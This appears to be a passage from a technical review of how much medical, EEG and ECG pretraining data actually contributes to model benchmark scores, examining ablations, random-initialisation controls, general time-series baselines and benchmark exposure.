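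One of the other mixtures repeated mainly clinical articles ten times and averaged only 58.7%. Compared with the unmodified collection, it raised the score on MMLU's professional medicine questions by 4 points, or 11 questions out of 272, but lowered the MedQA score by 2.9 points. Changing the mixture moved the average by up to 2.4 points, more than the 1.3 points gained from the unmodified articles. No copy trained on general text, so this experiment does not show how much of any gain came from medical content.

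*GLiNER-BioMed* (2025) compares general and biomedical training data for models that find biomedical terms in text. Scores are F1, which combines the share of a model's answers that are right with the share of the terms that it finds. A model trained only on general data scored 54.8, and one that combined synthetic biomedical pretraining with general post-training scored 59.8. A model trained only on biomedical data scored 42.1 because it missed most of the terms. The 5-point gain may come partly from extra training. The low score for biomedical data alone suggests that its value depends on the general data used with it.

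Huang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does the Signal Live?*, compared types of medical web text more systematically. They wanted to build a BERT-style model for French medical text. They trained the same small architecture from scratch on 12 corpora, using 20 billion tokens each time, and then fine-tuned each model on five tasks that involved finding terms in text and two that involved classifying documents.

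To combine the tasks, they rescaled the results so that the worst model on each task got 0 and the best got 100:

$$\text{scaled score} = 100 \times \frac{x - x_{\min}}{x_{\max} - x_{\min}}$$

These are the averages for half of the corpora:

| Training corpus | Average scaled score | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| PubMed text translated into French | 38.4 | 14.7 |
| Medical web pages, unfiltered | 45.0 | 15.5 |
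| NACHOS, an existing French medical corpus | 45.6 | 13.5 |
| Web pages with high educational quality | 59.2 | 10.1 |
| Web pages with many medical terms | 78.3 | 6.2 |
| Web pages meeting both conditions | 81.3 | 4.0 |

A page had "many medical terms" if they made up at least 10% of its characters. A threshold of 20% gave a lower score of 71.3, though the difference is within the margin of error. Huang and colleagues explain the advantage of pages with many medical terms by noting that BERT-style models learn by restoring hidden tokens, and on a page with few medical terms most of those tokens are ordinary words.

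The researchers also told language models to rewrite the web pages, keeping the medical facts and removing filler. Training on the original versions of 100,000 pages gave a score of 50.4, while training on rewritten versions gave scores from 2.4 to 97.6, depending on the prompt and the rewriting model. (These scores are on a different scale from those in the table.) Since all the versions came from the same pages, the way a corpus presents its medical content can evidently affect scores a lot.

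However, the scaled scores make the differences look larger than they are. The distance from 0 to 100 could be a few points of F1 or many. Huang and colleagues also tested their finished models and nine existing ones on Doctolib's own clinical records, in which the models had to find items such as diseases and drugs. All 11 had an F1 between 77.3 and 79.4.

ModernCamemBERT, a general French model, scored 78.6 on these records. It beat three of the four older French medical models and one of the two new ones, DoctoBERT-fr. Yet DoctoBERT-fr did best overall on the seven public tasks. On one of them, finding terms in text from the medical database MEDLINE, it scored 62.5, while CamemBERT, another general French model, scored 56.2. A benefit of medical pretraining on published text may therefore largely disappear on clinical records, especially after fine-tuning. All 12 corpora in the main experiment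 were medical, so the experiment had no matched control trained on general text.

### Removing parts of a fine-tuning corpus

Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues tested the effect of each part of their medical corpus, MeditronFO, on Apertus 8B and 70B. This is post-training data, so the experiment leaves the medical text in Apertus's pretraining corpus unchanged. After filtering, the corpus had 533,888 examples in four parts:

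- curated questions from public datasets, including MedQA, MedMCQA and PubMedQA (195,538)
- synthetic questions modelled on the curated ones (184,540)
- synthetic questions based on clinical guidelines (129,767)
- synthetic patient cases with a trap or other difficulty (24,043)

Fine-tuning on the full corpus raised Apertus 8B's average on four exam benchmarks from 46.49% to 49.81%, and its HealthBench score from 26.0% to 42.1%. Apertus 70B rose from 50.60% to 55.88% on the exams and from 39.4% to 49.3% on HealthBench. The researchers then repeated the fine-tuning with one part of the corpus missing, and once with only the curated questions. The table shows the change in exam score relative to the full corpus, with a 95% interval from a paired bootstrap.

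| Part removed | Training steps | Exam change, 8B (points) | Exam change, 70B (points) | HealthBench, 8B (%) | HealthBench, 70B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | about 724 | – | – | 42.1 | 49.3 |
| Curated questions | 560 | −2.19 (−3.26 to −1.08) | −3.39 (−4.40 to −2.41) | 40.7 | 46.4 |
| Synthetic questions | 402 | −1.04 (−2.09 to +0.02) | −1.03 (−2.03 to −0.07) | 42.1 | 48.8 |
| Guideline questions | 604 | +0.54 (−0.53 to +1.66) | −0.73 (−1.75 to +0.26) | 42.3 | 49.4 |
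| Patient cases | 603 | −0.36 (−1.34 to +0.76) | −0.20 (−1.16 to +0.83) | 42.5 | 48.3 |
| All but the curated questions | 163 | −0.79 (−1.92 to +0.37) | −1.81 (−2.94 to −0.78) | 41.5 | 49.1 |

The researchers did not replace what they removed, so the number of training steps fell with the size of the corpus. A lower score could therefore come from less training as well as from the missing content. But fewer steps cannot be the whole explanation, because removing the synthetic questions eliminated twice as many steps as removing the curated ones but lowered the exam scores by less than half as much.

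Only the curated questions had a clear effect at both sizes. The intervals account for chance variation in the test questions but not for variation between training runs. When the researchers fine-tuned Apertus 70B on the full corpus a second time, its exam average was 0.65 points lower than after the first run. That difference is close to the change from removing the guideline questions and more than half of the change from removing the synthetic ones.

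The curated questions are also the part of the corpus that most resembles the tests. Three of the four exam benchmarks come from the same datasets, although the researchers had removed the test questions. Without the curated questions, Apertus 70B scored 5.7 points lower on MedQA and 3.8 lower on MedMCQA. On MedXpertQA, a harder benchmark that is not among the corpus's sources, it scored only 1.3 points lower, and Apertus 8B's score did not fall. Training on the curated questions may therefore teach models the conventions of particular exams as well as medicine. The MedXpertQA evidence is limited, though, because both models scored below 18% on it, which left little room for their scores to fall.

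On HealthBench, Apertus 8B kept at least 91% of its improvement whichever part was missing, even in the version with less than a quarter of the training steps. Apertus 70B lost about 30% of its improvement without the curated questions, but only about 10% or less when any other single part was missing. Most of the improvement at both sizes therefore probably comes from something all the parts share. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b wrote the answers in every part, and fine-tuning on them increased the average length of Apertus 8B's replies from 1,644 to 5,023 characters. Adjusting for length reduces the gain on HealthBench from 16.1 points to 6.1.

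Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues compared kinds of medical data but did not isolate the effect of medical data as a whole. A useful control, which they did not run, would be to fine-tune Apertus on an equal number of non-medical questions, also answered by gpt-oss-120b. If its HealthBench score rose nearly as much, most of the gain would come from the style of the answers.

Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues measured how far their corpus closes the gap between two unrelated models. On the exams, Apertus 70B started 15.4 points behind MedGemma 27B, and fine-tuning closed 5.3 points of that gap, or 34%. This figure is specific to Apertus, as the same corpus raised Gemma 3 27B by only 0.6 points, with an interval that includes zero. Google's medical training put MedGemma 7.3 points above the same Gemma base model. However, Google used different data and methods, and Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues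 trained Gemma with a much lower learning rate than Apertus, so the comparison does not show which of these differences mattered.

A change in the training corpus can also affect a model's medical knowledge without changing its benchmark scores. Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment in *Nature Medicine* in which Alber and colleagues replaced a tiny share of the training text with medical misinformation. The resulting models made more harmful medical errors, but their scores on standard medical benchmarks stayed level.

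## Experiments on brain recordings

EEG models are small enough for researchers to run experiments that would be too expensive with large language models. In *Promises & Perils of EEG Foundation Models*, Maye-Lasserre, Nguyen and Simidjievski (2026) compared 23 published model configurations with untrained copies of the same networks. They also pretrained a small EEG model dozens of times, on real recordings and on altered versions of them. Pretraining clearly helped on some tasks, but in several cases it was not the reason one model outscored another.

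### How a model pretrains on EEG

An EEG consists of voltage traces, one for each electrode on the scalp. In the most common form of pretraining, the network reconstructs hidden patches of these traces from the visible ones. In the main experiments of Maye-Lasserre and colleagues, each patch was one second of one electrode's trace, and the program hid 75% of the patches. Training reduced the average difference between the predicted and real voltages.

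To isolate what pretraining contributes, Maye-Lasserre and colleagues mainly tested the models as frozen encoders, training only a small classifier on the outputs. The main kinds of task were:

- **Sleep staging:** assigning a stretch of sleep to one of five stages.
- **Clinical classification:** for example, telling normal recordings from abnormal ones.
- **Motor imagery:** working out which movement a person is imagining.
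- **Event-related potentials (ERPs):** detecting the brain's brief response to a particular stimulus.
- **Steady-state visual evoked potentials (SSVEPs):** working out which of several flickering lights a person is looking at, since the EEG oscillates at the same frequency as the light.

A good score does not show that pretraining helped, because even a network with random weights filters and mixes its input in many ways, some of which will be useful to a classifier. In the random-initialisation control, researchers measure this effect by freezing an untrained copy of the network and training the same kind of classifier on its features. They then subtract that classifier's score from the pretrained model's.

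Another control is a general time-series model pretrained on sequences such as weather and economic data. If it does as well as one pretrained on EEG, pretraining on EEG may be unnecessary.

Neither control isolates $E$, the effect of the domain data. The random copy has had no pretraining, so the difference between it and the EEG model includes any gain that pretraining on another signal could also have produced. The time-series model has been pretrained, but it usually has a different architecture, which could also affect the results.

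### The gain over a random copy

Maye-Lasserre and colleagues used 34 datasets, 27 of them from the five kinds of task above. They took up to 6,000 windows of four seconds from each, and no person's recordings appeared in both the training and the test data. For each encoder, they calculated

$$\Delta_{\text{pre}} = s(Z_P) - s(Z_0)$$

Here $Z_P$ is the output of the pretrained encoder, $Z_0$ is the output of its random copy, and $s$ is the test score, in Cohen's kappa, of a classifier trained on that output.

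They then repeated the comparison with handcrafted features, which engineers calculated from EEGs long before these models existed. These features describe how strong each frequency is at each electrode and how the signals at different electrodes vary together. If $H$ stands for the handcrafted features, the remaining gain is

$$\Delta_H = s([H, Z_P]) - s([H, Z_0])$$

Both classifiers now receive the handcrafted features $H$, so $\Delta_H$ measures what pretraining adds to them. The researchers compressed $H$ to at most the width of the encoder's output so that the handcrafted features would not greatly outnumber the learned ones.

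| Task | Random copy | Pretrained | Gain ($\Delta_{\text{pre}}$) | Gain with handcrafted features ($\Delta_H$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sleep staging | 0.269 | 0.431 | +0.162 | +0.007 |
| Clinical | 0.258 | 0.363 | +0.105 | +0.002 |
| SSVEP | 0.120 | 0.175 | +0.055 | +0.002 |
| Motor imagery | 0.075 | 0.104 | +0.029 | 0.000 |
| ERP | 0.018 | 0.015 | −0.002 | 0.000 |
| Average | – | – | +0.070 | +0.002 |

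Only the gains for sleep staging and clinical classification have 95% intervals that exclude zero. The other tasks were neither too easy nor too hard for pretraining to make a difference, since EEGNet, a small network the researchers trained from scratch on each task's labels, scored 0.41 on motor imagery and 0.26 on ERPs, far above the pretrained encoders.

With the handcrafted features, the average gain almost disappears. The strength of each frequency alone accounts for most of this reduction in sleep staging and clinical classification. A random network with handcrafted features also scored higher than a pretrained encoder without them in all five kinds of task, for example 0.564 against 0.431 in sleep staging.

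The pretrained encoders evidently learned a lot about sleep, but most of what the classifier could use was also in the handcrafted features. The zero for ERPs is less informative because all the ERP scores were close to chance.

The averages also hide some variation. Of 652 encoder-dataset pairs, 89 had a $\Delta_H$ whose 95% interval was entirely above zero, and 67 had one entirely below. Chance alone would produce about 16 of each, so pretraining probably adds something to the handcrafted features in some cases and interferes with them in others.

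One argument for pretraining is that it should help most when labelled recordings are scarce. Maye-Lasserre and colleagues tested this with only 32 labelled windows per category. Pretrained encoders scored on average 0.063 higher than randomly initialised copies, a slightly smaller gain than with all the labels. Adding a pretrained encoder to the handcrafted features raised the score by only 0.004 over the features alone, and the interval included zero.

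### Why one EEG model outscores another

On a motor-imagery dataset called Stieger2021, a pretrained model called REVE scored 0.304 and another, EEG-DINO, scored 0.125. The copies with random weights scored 0.256 and 0.077, so pretraining added about 0.05 to each model. The gap of 0.18 between them existed before either network had trained on any EEG, so it isn't evidence that REVE learned more from its recordings.

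The gap between any two pretrained models, A and B, can be split in this way:

$$s(Z_P^A) - s(Z_P^B) = \big[s(Z_0^A) - s(Z_0^B)\big] + \big[\Delta_{\text{pre}}^A - \Delta_{\text{pre}}^B\big]$$

The first bracket is the difference between the random copies, and the second is the difference in what pretraining added. Other examples from the study show how misleading the total can be:

| Dataset | Model | Random copy | Pretrained | Gain |
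|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stieger2021 (motor imagery) | REVE | 0.256 | 0.304 | +0.047 |
| | EEG-DINO | 0.077 | 0.125 | +0.048 |
| Lee2019 (SSVEP) | REVE | 0.583 | 0.816 | +0.233 |
| | CBraMod | 0.063 | 0.674 | +0.611 |
| | BIOT | 0.866 | 0.645 | −0.220 |
| ISRUC (sleep) | EEGPT | 0.448 | 0.494 | +0.046 |
| | CSBrain | 0.171 | 0.417 | +0.246 |

On the sleep dataset, EEGPT beat CSBrain even though pretraining had helped CSBrain five times as much. On the SSVEP dataset, an untrained BIOT beat all three pretrained models.

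Maye-Lasserre and colleagues chose these cases to make the point, so they may not be typical. Besides the architecture, a random copy's score depends on how the model prepares its input, how well its output suits the classifier and which random weights it received, and the researchers tested only one random copy of each model. Still, the Stieger2021 result is a clear counterexample to inferring exposure from a score gap, because both models had trained on EEG and pretraining contributed essentially nothing to the difference between their scores.

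### Pretraining without waveforms or timing

To find out what models learn from EEG, Maye-Lasserre and colleagues altered the recordings before pretraining. Any signal can be written as a sum of waves, each with a frequency, a strength and a phase, which determines where its peaks fall. The researchers shifted the phase at each frequency by a random amount, using the same shift for every electrode:

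$$\tilde{X}_c(k) = X_c(k)\,e^{i\phi_k}$$

Here $X_c(k)$ is the wave at frequency $k$ and electrode $c$, and $\phi_k$ is the random shift. The strength of each frequency stays the same, and so do the phase differences between electrodes, because every electrode gets the same shift at a given frequency. But the shifts change how waves of different frequencies line up, which changes the shape of the signal and the timing of events in it. For example, a sharp spike depends on many waves peaking at once, so random shifts usually break it up.

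The researchers pretrained REVE-small, a 12.7-million-parameter version of REVE, on real hospital recordings, on this altered version, and on three other altered versions. They then froze each encoder and tested it on six datasets of real EEG. They also trained EEGNet with labels on each version of the test datasets to check whether the information needed for the tasks was still there.

| Signal | Pretrained encoder, tested on real EEG | EEGNet, trained and tested on this signal |
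|---|---|---|
| Real EEG | 0.347 | 0.523 |
| Same phase shifts at all electrodes | 0.349 | 0.373 |
| Separate phase shifts at each electrode | 0.283 | 0.284 |
| Noise with the same relationships between electrodes | 0.262 | 0.118 |
| Noise with only the same mean and variance | 0.154 | 0.000 |
| No pretraining | 0.146 | – |

Pretraining on the phase-shifted signals worked as well as pretraining on real EEG (difference 0.002, 95% interval −0.008 to 0.012). The result was similar when the researchers used a larger network, five times as much training, or a different pretraining task. It also held on average for LaBraM, a model with another architecture. On a wider set of 27 datasets, real EEG had a small advantage of about 0.01 for most of the models that benefited from pretraining.

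These comparisons are close to matched controls, since only the data changes. Real EEG raised the score by 0.193 over plain noise but gave no improvement over the phase-shifted version, so the large gain didn't depend on the waveforms or timing in the EEG. The experiment doesn't show that models could do without EEG, because the phase-shifted signals kept the frequencies and the relationships between electrodes of real EEG.

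The EEGNet results help to explain why pretraining is so uneven. The phase shifts barely affected sleep staging, clinical classification or SSVEPs. But EEGNet's ERP score fell from 0.341 to zero, and its scores on two motor-imagery datasets fell from 0.440 to 0.168 and from 0.395 to 0.075. These tasks need the timing information that the models seem not to gain from pretraining. (An ECG diagnosis also often depends on the shape and timing of waves, so the result may not carry over to heart recordings.)

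### More recordings, or more relevant ones

Maye-Lasserre and colleagues found little sign that more data or more relevant data helps, as it should if a lack of suitable data were the reason for the poor results on motor imagery and ERPs. When they pretrained REVE-small on between 22 and 23,164 hours of hospital recordings, going beyond 222 hours raised the gain by no more than 0.012 on any kind of task. The gain was also unrelated to the hours of EEG used in pretraining among the published models, although there were too few models to detect a weak relationship.

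They also pretrained a medium-sized REVE model on three collections. The one with only motor-imagery recordings led to the smallest gain on motor imagery. Another was a mixture of 23 public datasets that included the unlabelled recordings from six of the test datasets, even those of the test subjects. This is benchmark exposure, but compared with pretraining on the hospital recordings, it changed the gain on those datasets by only 0.010 for motor imagery and −0.003 for ERPs.

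Pretraining on similar recordings did help on clinical tasks. Two of the clinical datasets came from the same hospital archive as the main pretraining collection, and pretraining on that collection gave scores 0.09 higher on them than pretraining on the mixture. The researchers had removed one of these datasets' recordings from the collection. They ran each experiment only once, so small differences between collections may be due to chance.

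A further experiment suggests that the pretraining task is the problem. The researchers pretrained REVE-small on motor-imagery recordings by reconstruction alone, and a classifier on the frozen encoder scored 0.074 on new people. They then trained a second copy on the same recordings, with a small added reward for predicting the imagined movement. This copy scored 0.367 and was less than 1% worse at reconstruction. For ERPs, the same change raised the score from 0.005 to 0.277.

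The researchers then stopped training the second copy to predict the labels and continued with reconstruction alone. Its motor-imagery score fell to 0.146, compared with 0.291 for a version that kept the label training, and its ERP score fell to 0.013, compared with 0.260. A low score is therefore poor evidence that a model never trained on relevant recordings, as was also the case with the ECG models tested at KAIST.

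### General time-series models as a control

Kontras, Osselaer and colleagues (2026), in *NeuroAtlas*, compared EEG models with three families of general time-series models (Chronos, Moirai and MOMENT). Their benchmark has 42 datasets and about 260,000 hours of recordings, covering epilepsy, sleep, estimating age from EEG, and brain-computer interfaces. They froze all the models and trained linear classifiers on the outputs. The EEG models did not consistently beat the general ones.

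The seizure-detection score was the average share of seizures detected over a range of false-alarm rates. An untrained copy of CBraMod scored 0.44, and most pretrained models of every type scored within about 0.05 of that. The exceptions were two EEG models, NeuroLM and REVE, which both scored 0.55. They also ranked in the top three on most of the seven seizure datasets, more often than chance would explain.

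CBraMod was the only model with a random copy in this study. Random copies of different architectures can score very differently, so CBraMod's cannot be used to work out how much of NeuroLM's or REVE's lead came from pretraining. Maye-Lasserre and colleagues compared NeuroLM with its own random copy and found a large average gain of 0.350 on clinical tasks, so pretraining probably contributed to its lead in seizure detection too. However, the clinical gain disappeared when the classifiers for both versions of NeuroLM also had the handcrafted features.

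In sleep staging, models trained with labels on long sequences did best because they used the context of neighbouring 30-second segments. When Kontras and colleagues removed that context, the EEG models, the general models and the label-trained models did about equally well. In age estimation, a model built on handcrafted sleep features was the most consistent, although its developers had designed and trained it for that purpose.

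On the motor-imagery task, most EEG models at first scored significantly above chance. They no longer did so after the researchers filtered the signals and cut the first second after each cue to reduce the influence of eye movements. Some of the models' apparent success may therefore have reflected eye movements in the signals.

At least one of the general models may have been trained on EEG. Kontras and colleagues describe the models' training data as free of EEG, but *Temporal Feature Extractors in EEG Foundation Models* (Yüce, Leffler and colleagues, 2026) lists EEG among the sources used to train MOMENT. If that is correct, MOMENT is a weaker control than it seems.

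Gnassounou, Moakher and colleagues (2025) used a cleaner control in *Leveraging Generic Time Series Foundation Models for EEG Classification*. They compared CBraMod, which had trained on about 1.1 million EEG samples, with two versions of Mantis, a general time-series model. One version had trained on 1.8 million real series, a small portion of them EEG, and the other on a million computer-generated series. Unlike in the other studies, they fine-tuned each entire network on the labelled recordings, because freezing the encoders had greatly reduced performance.

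On sleep staging, the version of Mantis trained on real series beat CBraMod on all eight datasets, and the version trained on artificial series beat it on seven. On two motor-imagery datasets, the best model depended on the dataset and the measure. Gnassounou and colleagues concluded that general models can transfer well to EEG.

Their results for untrained networks allow a closer look. These are the average F1 scores on the seven sleep datasets for which every version has a result:

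| Model | Untrained | Pretrained | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBraMod, on EEG | 78.4 | 80.5 | 2.1 |
| Mantis, on real series | 79.8 | 81.6 | 1.9 |
| Mantis, on artificial series | 79.8 | 81.3 | 1.5 |

Mantis, the general model, was 1.4 points ahead of CBraMod, the EEG model, before any pretraining. Pretraining on EEG then helped CBraMod slightly more than pretraining on other series helped Mantis. Mantis's lead is therefore probably due mainly to its architecture or the classifier attached to it, and isn't evidence that general data is better than EEG data. However, a network can get most of the same benefit from artificial series that contain no EEG. The differences are small, and on some datasets the scores varied by several points between runs.

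Yüce and colleagues tried to keep the architecture more nearly constant. They built three versions of one EEG model, which first processed each two-second patch with a simple linear layer, a convolutional network or a frozen copy of MOMENT. On motor imagery, with the pretrained parts frozen, the versions had kappas of 0.397, 0.394 and 0.369, respectively. On emotion recognition they had 0.279, 0.318 and 0.321. No two versions differed significantly after correction for multiple tests. The researchers trained the rest of the network on EEG in all three versions, so the study shows that a general model can replace one component, but not that it can replace pretraining on EEG.

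### The case for EEG pretraining

In both sleep staging and clinical classification, pretraining closed an average of 63% of the gap between a random copy of the encoder and EEGNet. The frozen REVE encoders that Maye-Lasserre and colleagues pretrained themselves matched or beat EEGNet on one sleep dataset and one clinical dataset. A pretrained model would help on these tasks when handcrafted features aren't available.

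A few published models also kept a gain when the handcrafted features were available. REVE's gain averaged 0.066 on ERPs, where most models were at chance, and the gain of LEAD, a model for detecting Alzheimer's disease, averaged 0.058 on clinical tasks. These are the largest of more than 100 averages, each for one model on one kind of task, so some of their size could be luck. But they are reason enough not to treat the overall average as a limit on what EEG pretraining can do.

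Freezing the encoder might also understate the value of pretraining. Developers often fine-tune the whole network, and pretrained weights might be a better starting point than their frozen outputs suggest. Maye-Lasserre and colleagues tested this with REVE on five datasets, without the handcrafted features. Fine-tuning raised the pretrained network's score by 0.05 and its random copy's score by 0.06, which narrowed the gap between them from 0.176 to 0.165. Training only a small set of added weights gave a similar gap of 0.181.

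The check partly supports the objection. The gap on motor imagery grew from 0.053 to 0.120 after fine-tuning. The overall gap grew from 0.122 to 0.200 when the researchers averaged the encoder's outputs before classification instead of learning how to weight them. The pretrained network also learned faster on sleep, clinical and SSVEP tasks. It neared its best score in one to about two passes through the data, while the random copy took five to nine. But the fine-tuned REVE did slightly worse than EEGNet on motor imagery and much worse on ERPs.

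REVE was the only model in this check, and it gained more from pretraining than most. The sleep results of Gnassounou and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning can also shrink the benefit. CBraMod's frozen encoder gained an average of 0.271 kappa on sleep staging in the study by Maye-Lasserre and colleagues, but its fine-tuned version gained only about 2 points of F1. The datasets and measures differ, so the figures are not directly comparable. A likely reason is that a network trained on plenty of labelled sleep recordings can learn from them most of what pretraining would have taught it.

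## Experiments on heart recordings and medical images

In the EEG experiments, pretraining helped with sleep staging and clinical classification, but it was often not the reason one model outscored another. Results for heart recordings could differ, because an ECG diagnosis often depends on the exact shape and timing of waves, and researchers have millions of ECGs to pretrain on. Chest X-rays allow a further check, since a model trained on ordinary photographs is an obvious comparison for one trained on medical images.

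A model may also score highly on an ECG benchmark because its training data contained ECG recordings, text about ECGs, or recordings from the benchmark's own dataset. These kinds of exposure can have quite different effects.

### A large gap between different networks

*How Do Electrocardiogram Models Scale?* (Li, Bonassi and colleagues, 2026) compares eight pretrained ECG models, fine-tuned on ten tasks, with 14 networks trained from scratch on the same tasks. It reports AUROC (the same measure as AUC), which measures how well a model distinguishes recordings with a condition from those without it. The table shows the best pretrained model (ECG-FM), another pretrained model, and the best from-scratch network of each main type, convolutional (InceptionTime) and transformer (PatchTST).

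| Task | ECG-FM, pretrained | ResNet (Ribeiro), pretrained | InceptionTime, from scratch | PatchTST, from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PTB-XL, average of five label sets | 0.913 | 0.906 | 0.915 | 0.804 |
| CPSC2018, diagnoses | 0.969 | 0.948 | 0.962 | 0.868 |
| EchoNext, structural heart disease | 0.819 | 0.800 | 0.791 | 0.728 |
| MIMIC, intensive care | 0.789 | 0.755 | 0.690 | 0.706 |
| MIMIC, death | 0.863 | 0.816 | 0.737 | 0.773 |
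| MIMIC, patient's sex | 0.941 | 0.913 | 0.778 | 0.823 |
| Mean | 0.882 | 0.856 | 0.812 | 0.784 |

ECG-FM's lead of 0.07 over InceptionTime may not be due to pretraining, because the two networks differ in many other ways. ECG-FM is a transformer with 91 million parameters, while InceptionTime is a convolutional network with half a million. The three MIMIC tasks, which all use data from one hospital, account for 92% of the lead, and InceptionTime was slightly ahead on PTB-XL.

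If ECG-FM's pretraining data included MIMIC recordings, benchmark exposure could have raised its scores on those tasks. But this exposure is unlikely to be the main reason for the gap, because the pretrained ResNet also did far better on them than the from-scratch networks, and its developers pretrained it on a separate collection of 2.3 million Brazilian ECGs.

### The same network with and without pretraining

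In *Pretraining Strategies and Scaling for ECG Foundation Models*, Al-Masud and Strodthoff (2026) pretrained the same network in five ways on up to 11 million ECGs. They used S4, an architecture designed for long signals, with only 3 million parameters. They fine-tuned each version on 26 tasks and compared it with an S4 network trained from scratch. The best method overall was contrastive predictive coding (CPC), in which the network reads part of a recording and has to pick out the true continuation from among other stretches of the same recording.

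They published results at three pretraining scales for 11 of the tests, ten on diagnosis and one on structural heart disease. The averages for CPC, and for two other architectures pretrained in the same way, are as follows:

| Network | ECGs used in pretraining | Average AUROC, 11 tests |
|---|---|---|
| S4 | none | 0.924 |
| S4 | 106,000 | 0.918 |
| S4 | 753,000 | 0.932 |
| S4 | 11 million | 0.932 |
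| Transformer | 753,000 | 0.901 |
| Net1D (convolutional) | 753,000 | 0.898 |

Al-Masud and Strodthoff found that pretraining on 11 million ECGs raised the average AUROC by only 0.008. The gain was at most 0.02 on 20 of the 21 tasks scored by AUROC, and 0.045 on the other, a small dataset called CPSC-Extra. That larger gain may be due to the choice of baseline. On CPSC-Extra, the pretrained model, CPC, scored 0.897 and the main baseline scored 0.852, but a deeper S4 network, also trained from scratch, scored 0.888. Compared with the deeper network, the average gain from pretraining is 0.006.

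The choice of architecture changed scores by more than 0.03. An S4 network with no ECG pretraining outscored a transformer pretrained on 753,000 ECGs, so inferring from these two scores which model had more prior exposure to ECGs would give the wrong answer.

Pretraining also gave little advantage when the encoder was frozen. A frozen CPC encoder with a small trained classifier beat the network trained from scratch on only five of the 26 tasks, and by 0.005 or less on four of those.

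These results also cast doubt on the from-scratch scores for MIMIC in the study by Li and colleagues. The S4 baseline scored 0.919 for sex, 0.793 for death and 0.745 for intensive care, far above InceptionTime's scores. The two studies may have divided or prepared the data differently, but if the scores are comparable, replacing InceptionTime with S4 would cut ECG-FM's average lead on these three tasks from 0.13 to 0.05.

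### BenchECG, and larger gains from pretraining

Pretraining made more difference in *BenchECG and xECG* (Lunelli, Nicolson and colleagues, 2025). BenchECG is a benchmark of ten tasks, with data ranging from ten-second hospital ECGs to overnight recordings. Its rules exclude models pretrained on its test datasets. The researchers' own model, xECG, is a 57-million-parameter recurrent network, which processes a signal step by step and retains information from earlier steps. They also trained an identical network without pretraining.

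| Task and measure | From scratch | Pretrained |
|---|---|---|
| Types of heartbeat, MIT-BIH (F1) | 0.402 | 0.677 |
| Sleep apnoea, overnight ECG (AUROC) | 0.853 | 0.932 |
| Diagnoses, PTB-XL (AUROC) | 0.891 | 0.928 |
| Diagnoses, CPSC2018 (AUROC) | 0.951 | 0.981 |
| Locating heartbeats, MIT-BIH (F1) | 0.889 | 0.921 |
| Atrial fibrillation from a wrist sensor (AUROC) | 0.876 | 0.887 |
| Locating heartbeats during exercise (F1) | 0.966 | 0.968 |

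Pretraining raised xECG's score on PTB-XL by 0.037, much more than any gain S4 made there. However, the pretrained xECG only matched what other architectures achieve without pretraining. Trained from scratch, InceptionTime scored 0.926 and S4 scored 0.932 on the same five broad diagnostic categories. Pretraining may have helped xECG mainly because such a large network is difficult to train on fewer than 20,000 labelled recordings.

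The sleep apnoea results show that comparisons between models can be misleading. The recurrent network scored 0.853 without pretraining, while ST-MEM, the best of the rival pretrained models, scored 0.702. The recurrent network could process long stretches of the night, but the rival models could process only ten seconds at a time. When Lunelli and colleagues applied xECG's pretraining method to a transformer, it scored only 0.638.

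ECGFounder was trained on about 10 million ECGs and was among the best models on PTB-XL. But when the task was to locate each heartbeat to within 20 milliseconds, its F1 on MIT-BIH was 0.011, because its convolutional design summarises the signal and discards the fine timing. Someone who saw only that score might wrongly attribute it to a lack of training on ECGs.

Lunelli and colleagues compare the networks more cleanly than they describe the pretraining data. They say in one place that xECG's corpus contains about 8 million ECGs, but the collections they list add up to about 2.4 million.

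### How much the benchmark's own recordings help

Al-Masud and Strodthoff also took a six-layer S4 network pretrained on 11 million ECGs and continued pretraining it on each task's dataset, without labels, before fine-tuning it as usual. The average on the same 11 tests rose from 0.922 to 0.928.

That gain is about as large as the whole benefit of the 11 million other ECGs, although the datasets for these tasks have between 3,441 and 82,543 recordings. The network could achieve it without memorising any test recordings, because recordings from one source share equipment, patients and local habits, which a network can adapt to without labels.

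Al-Masud and Strodthoff attribute the strong diagnostic results of ECG-JEPA, another group's model, partly to its pretraining data, which included some of the test datasets. ECG-JEPA was pretrained on both the Chapman and Ningbo datasets, but it beat their CPC model by 0.972 to 0.963 on Chapman and scored slightly lower on Ningbo, 0.973 to 0.974.

As in the EEG study, exposure to unlabelled benchmark data had only a small effect. But when models' scores differ by a few thousandths, a small effect can change which one ranks first.

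### More recordings, and the right pretraining task

Al-Masud and Strodthoff conclude that more pretraining data continues to help up to 11 million ECGs. Their CPC results only partly support this. The average rose by 0.013 between 106,000 and 753,000 ECGs, then hardly changed as the collection grew another 15-fold. With JEPA, another of their methods, it rose from 0.926 to 0.929 over that last increase. Models pretrained on larger collections also trained for more steps, so even the early gain may not come only from seeing more patients.

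Li and colleagues avoided this problem by giving all their networks the same maximum number of training steps, though they stopped a run early if it began to overfit. They pretrained more than 120 networks, with 20,000 to 200 million parameters, on different portions of the Brazilian collection. Some networks learned from cardiologists' labels for six rhythm and conduction disorders, while others learned without labels, by matching two segments of the same ECG or filling in hidden heartbeats. They then froze each network and trained a linear classifier on its outputs for 11 new tasks.

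Pretraining on more recordings, with or without labels, reduced the error on new tasks, but the benefit depended on the task. As the collection grew, convolutional networks pretrained with labels overtook the others on several diagnostic tasks, including identifying rhythms in PTB-XL. Networks pretrained without labels remained better at predicting sex and structural heart disease, which differ greatly from the six labels.

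To measure this, Li and colleagues related the error on the pretraining task to the error on the new one:

$$\Delta L_{\text{new}} \approx K\,(\Delta L_{\text{pre}})^{\kappa}$$

Each $\Delta L$ is the amount by which the error exceeds its estimated minimum, $K$ is a constant, and the exponent $\kappa$ (unrelated to Cohen's kappa) describes how strongly improvement in pretraining carries over to the new task. For structural heart disease, $\kappa$ was 0.339 for transformers pretrained without labels and 0.050 for those pretrained with labels. Halving the excess error in pretraining would therefore remove 21% of the excess error on the new task without labels in pretraining, and 3% with them.

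The researchers report advantages of up to 7.6 times in $\kappa$ for pretraining without labels. That ratio deserves some caution because eight of their 44 exponents are exactly 0.050, probably the lowest value the fitting procedure allowed. If so, the ratio depends partly on where that limit was set. For intensive care, the exponent for transformers was 0.050 with or without labels.

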